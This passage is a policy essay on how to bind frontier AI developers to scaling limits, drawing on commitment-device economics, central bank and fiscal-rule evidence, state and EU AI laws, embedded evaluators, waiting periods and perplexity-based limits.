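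| Arrangement | Ordinary threshold (80%) | Emergency (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | Pauses: 0 | Pauses: 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | Continues: −5 | Continues: 30 | 2 |
| Rule with an override that costs 4 | Pauses: 0 | Continues: 30 − 4 = 26 | 5.2 |
| Same override, once continuing is worth 10 to executives | Continues: −5 − 4 = −9 | Continues: 26 | −2 |

Any cost between 2 and 30 for breaking the rule would make the executives break it only when they should. But a fixed dollar penalty can stop deterring them as models become more valuable. If the penalty stays at 4, they will pay it every time and continue scaling, which is worse than having no rule.

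Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best way to limit someone who is tempted to spend too much now and save too little, but who alone knows how urgent the spending is. The rule-maker can't just allow more spending in urgent cases, because the person would call every case urgent. Under a fairly mild condition on how the urgency varies, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave the person free otherwise.

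A simplified version with scaling in place of spending shows where to put the limit. Let θ be the benefit of scaling this year, which only the developer knows and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Scaling at speed s is worth θs − s²/2, where the second term is the harm, so the ideal speed is θ. A developer that gives the harm only half its proper weight will choose 2θ, twice the ideal. The best cap is the speed that would be ideal on average in the years when the cap binds. A cap of s binds when θ is above s/2, and the average θ in those years is (1 + s/2)/2. Therefore:

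s = (1 + s/2)/2, so s = 2/3

With this cap, the developer gets an average of 0.148, compared with 0.167 if it had perfect self-control. It would get 0.125 if the rule-maker fixed the speed at 0.5 every year, and 0 if it had complete freedom, because the harm from going too fast would cancel the whole benefit. The cap can be looser when the temptation is weaker. If the developer gave the harm 80% of its proper weight, the best cap would be 0.83, and it would bind in one year in three instead of two in three.

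A cap partly answers Karnofsky's point that nobody can describe in advance when a pause would be right. To set one, a rule-maker needs a way to measure speed and a rough idea of how strong the temptation is, but doesn't need to foresee each situation. Amador and his co-authors assume that the chooser can't break the cap, but in practice somebody has to enforce it.

### Evidence from central banks and budgets

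Many governments have tried to restrain themselves by making their central banks independent. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so the countries with low inflation did not seem to have given up growth or jobs to get it.

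The comparison can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Adam Posen argued that strong opposition to inflation from banks and other financial firms brings about both an independent central bank and low inflation. Later researchers have tried to isolate the effect of independence. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) combined 59 studies and found that journals had favoured striking results, but that a real effect remained after correcting for this. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that reforms did most in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints. Reforms had little left to fix where politicians were already well restrained, and politicians who faced no restraints could ignore the new law.

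Turkey is an example of the second problem. Its central bank was independent by law, but President Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

Fiscal rules, which limit government deficits or debt, have a weaker record. Caselli and Reynaud studied 142 countries over thirty years in *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Better Fiscal Balances?* (2020). Countries with rules had smaller deficits, but careful governments are also more likely to adopt rules. To separate the two effects, they looked at countries that seemed to have adopted rules because their neighbours had. They then found no average benefit, although well-designed rules still helped.

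The clearest causal evidence comes from Italy, where the national government relaxed its limits on municipal deficits in 2001, but only for towns with fewer than 5,000 people. *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?* (Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano, 2016) compared towns just above and just below that size, before and after the change. The towns with relaxed limits moved from balanced budgets to deficits of about 2% of their total budgets. The limits had therefore been restraining them, but the national government had imposed those limits and the towns couldn't change them.

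Rules work less well when their enforcers may need leniency themselves. In 2003, EU finance ministers declined to move towards penalties against France and Germany, which had broken the EU's deficit limit. The other ministers knew that their own countries might break it later. AI developers that agreed to police one another would have a similar reason to be lenient.

Germany's own debt limit was harder to escape because it is in the constitution. Parliament needed a two-thirds majority to loosen it in March 2025. Parliament can also suspend the limit in an emergency, and did so every year from 2020 to 2023. But when the government tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, the Constitutional Court blocked the transfer. The emergency clause made the limit flexible, and the court kept the government from using the clause for other purposes. No developer's safety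 framework has an equivalent of that court.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives safety frameworks some legal force. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If it breaks that framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue for any of them.

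However, SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework. After a significant change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It could therefore loosen a threshold, take a model past the old one, and explain the change later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on timing, because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. SB 53 also doesn't require a framework to include any condition for stopping.

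The law still makes it riskier for a developer to break a promise quietly. If a developer's framework requires a pause, the developer must pause, amend the framework publicly, or risk a penalty. The law also prohibits it from making materially false statements about its compliance. This is a version of Lohmann's costly override, though the deterrent is probably weak.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They replaced this legal stop rule before it applied to anyone. The new text, which is much closer to California's law, requires developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them revise those frameworks.

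Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, will also require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor is likely to notice if a developer secretly breaks its framework, but may have little to object to if the developer amends the framework first. Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported, and has since called for "more serious and binding regulation".

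The laws may also miss some models that legislators meant to cover. California counts a model as frontier only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than this.

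The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a stop rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must follow its own framework, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. It can still change those criteria, but it must send any update to the framework, with the reasons, to the regulator, the EU's AI Office.

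A company that leaves the code is still subject to the Act. The European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Because the maximum fine grows with turnover, a large company is less likely to treat it as a minor expense. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may do little to restrict a model that a company uses only in its own American offices.

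### Boards, trusts and slow amendments

Companies can also divide power internally. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has some influence over the board, but it can't veto a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Shareholders who wanted faster scaling would have to organise openly, which is a real obstacle, but they wouldn't need permission from anyone without a financial stake.

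OpenAI has an internal check that outsiders can help enforce. In October 2025, it restructured under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A safety committee of its nonprofit parent can require OpenAI to take precautions, up to halting a model's release, and directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. OpenAI can't change these terms as easily as its Preparedness Framework. But the committee's members still have to be willing to use their power, and halting a release doesn't stop the company from training the next model.

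Neither company makes its threshold rules harder to loosen than to tighten. A simple way to do this would be to have any loosening take effect six months after it is approved, much as Kydland and Prescott wanted new economic rules to take effect only after a lag. The developer in the earlier example of present bias preferred to stop when it judged one period in advance, so it would refuse an exception it had to approve that early. If a threshold was wrong from the start, the delay would only postpone its correction. A developer could reduce this problem by allowing faster exceptions if an outside body consents.

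### Evaluators inside the companies

Enforcing a rule requires knowing whether the developer has broken it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

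Anthropic has since let in METR staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The evaluators publish their own findings, but the companies can remove confidential information, and OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. In its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR had the right to say when the company had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. This right makes selective editing riskier for the company, although METR could not always describe the missing material clearly without revealing it.

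These evaluators can't stop a training run or a release. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors can issue legally binding orders. Even that power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but had not forced it to fix them in time.

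Evaluators may also go easy on a company that can replace them next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

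Anthropic's proposal for a federal law contains a similar idea. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from shopping for a lenient one. OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

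### A wait before each step

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists its five parts:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally
- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block internal training as well as releases
- embedded evaluators
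- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one
- capability thresholds that a model may not pass without matching gains in safety and security

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*), while Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats the gap as a sign of the pressure on developers to keep up with one another, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

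The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. How much it does so depends on how often new models arrive. If a company trained a frontier model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean that its researchers always worked with the previous model. With a 14-day wait, they would do so about a sixth of the time.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that models will take six more generations to become extremely dangerous, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers would keep working with older models during the waits.

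One advantage of a waiting period over most capability thresholds is that nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous, so staff have less reason to bias their judgement. They would still have to decide whether the new model was significantly more capable than the last one. A developer could try to avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to trigger it, unless the law required each new model to be compared with a fixed earlier one.

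### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

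A rule that made developers prove their case before continuing, and held their competitors to the same limit, would still work stage by stage. It would differ from developers' usual practice in ways that address a moving baseline and the fear of falling behind. It would do less about present bias, since developers would still be judging their safeguards when a valuable model was almost ready.

The plan would be firmer if developers fixed each test well before they reached the threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had suggested something like this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He asks for an industry standard that names a first limit and what developers must achieve before they go beyond it, in a passage that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes in full. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a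 model's written reasoning. Such a standard would be an if-then commitment shared by several companies.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. In a commentary, Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if a real standard follows, but for now a developer could endorse the whole proposal without changing its plans.

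The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed on 29 September, has a similar weakness. Altman, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices to make their systems safer. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement by early December. A company that signed it might still hesitate to be the first to withdraw, especially with the government watching.

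The table sets out who could undo the main commitments and proposals.

| Device | Who can undo it? | How fast? | At what cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | Its leadership or board | Within a day, once they agree | Criticism, and a published explanation in California |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, though a developer can avoid a rule by amending its framework | Months for the law, a day for the framework | Up to $1 million for breaking a framework instead of amending it |
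| The EU's AI Act | EU legislators | Probably years | For a developer that breaks it, up to 3% of turnover |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by ending their access | As fast as the contract allows | Public suspicion |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | At any time | Criticism |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Congress and the president | Probably months | Depends on the penalties in the law |
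| OpenAI's evolving limits | Unclear | Unclear | None specified |
| White House accord | Any company that signed it | At any time | Criticism, and perhaps the government's displeasure |

### A line that outsiders can check

These devices can enforce a limit only if someone can measure it. Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in pre-training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The model gives a probability, p, to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens.

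Perplexity's advantage is that it is a single number and, unlike many tests, doesn't run out of difficult questions. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not capture. Pachocki expects new and possibly surprising abilities when the loss of OpenAI's models falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but can't say which ones.

Developers could reach those thresholds quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the old rate, the loss would take eleven months to fall from 0.70 to 0.68, and at the new rate it would take less than seven weeks. If developers set a threshold at every 0.02 drop in loss, they might have to decide about eight times a year whether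 to continue, which would leave little time to develop better safeguards between decisions.

Davidmanheim points out that per-token losses aren't directly comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. The model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that splits it into 140 has a loss of 0.71 and looks much better. Developers could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage. They would also need to test every model on the same text, which none of the models had been trained on.

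A more serious weakness is that perplexity does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning after pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would therefore have registered almost none of OpenAI's progress in that period, including its move to reasoning models.

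Kaplan has published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki's and wants to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it has drawbacks that other rules would have to correct. Lorica picks out two of these drawbacks, that developers would have a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the time to discover better ways of training.

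Larsen, Lifland and Westover make the second point in more detail in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). While a limit held, companies would build up methods that they were not allowed to use on their largest models. If the limit ended, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump back towards its old path. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would prefer a rule that also slowed research into new methods.

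Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that appear there. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating. They still favour a perplexity limit with a reasonable third party in charge, since even a limited standard would give people something to improve.

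Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure is closer to the danger that a waiting period addresses, but outsiders would need a lot of access to check it, and companies might define "research" differently. Testing AI abilities directly is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

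| Measure | What it misses | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Better methods | Get more out of the same computing power |
| Perplexity | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the model worse at predicting the test text but no less capable |
| Tests of ability | Dangers that nobody tests for | Test too little, or choose favourable evidence |
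| AI's share of research | How dangerous a model is in other ways | Count some of AI's work as human work |

A developer would find it hard to evade all four measures at once. But a rule that uses several measures has to specify what happens when they disagree, because if the developer gets to decide, it regains its discretion.

### Objections

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. This is a reasonable concern about audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionately more. It applies much less to a waiting period, which sets a company back most when its new model would speed up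 its research most. The plan also covers only companies at or near the frontier. Sacks would have a stronger case if legislators extended it to less advanced companies, or if they wrote Anthropic's existing procedures into law and made its rivals adopt them.

Other critics think the proposals allow far too much. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that developers will soon find strong evidence that resuming after reaching a limit is safe. If he is right, an honest version of OpenAI's rule would halt progress at the first threshold for a long time, and developers would face great pressure to accept weaker evidence. He would rather cap the computing power companies may use, or make them wait before deploying a model, since neither requires anyone to prove a model is safe.

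Slowing American companies could also help China. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If a new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets a company back 45 days. A lead of six to twelve months would last four to eight such waits if Chinese companies did not slow down. Amodei thinks the United States can protect its lead with export controls, and his September essay, quoted by ABC News, says that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

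Competitors may need the government's help even to agree among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says antitrust law or similar constraints make some useful kinds of coordination legally difficult. Altman thinks companies can start work on safety without an antitrust exemption.

A government that took over the decision could also be tempted to let a developer past a limit, because it might want a powerful model for its own defence or intelligence agencies. Congress could also override all the state laws at once with a weaker federal law. Amodei opposes this, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed every rule.
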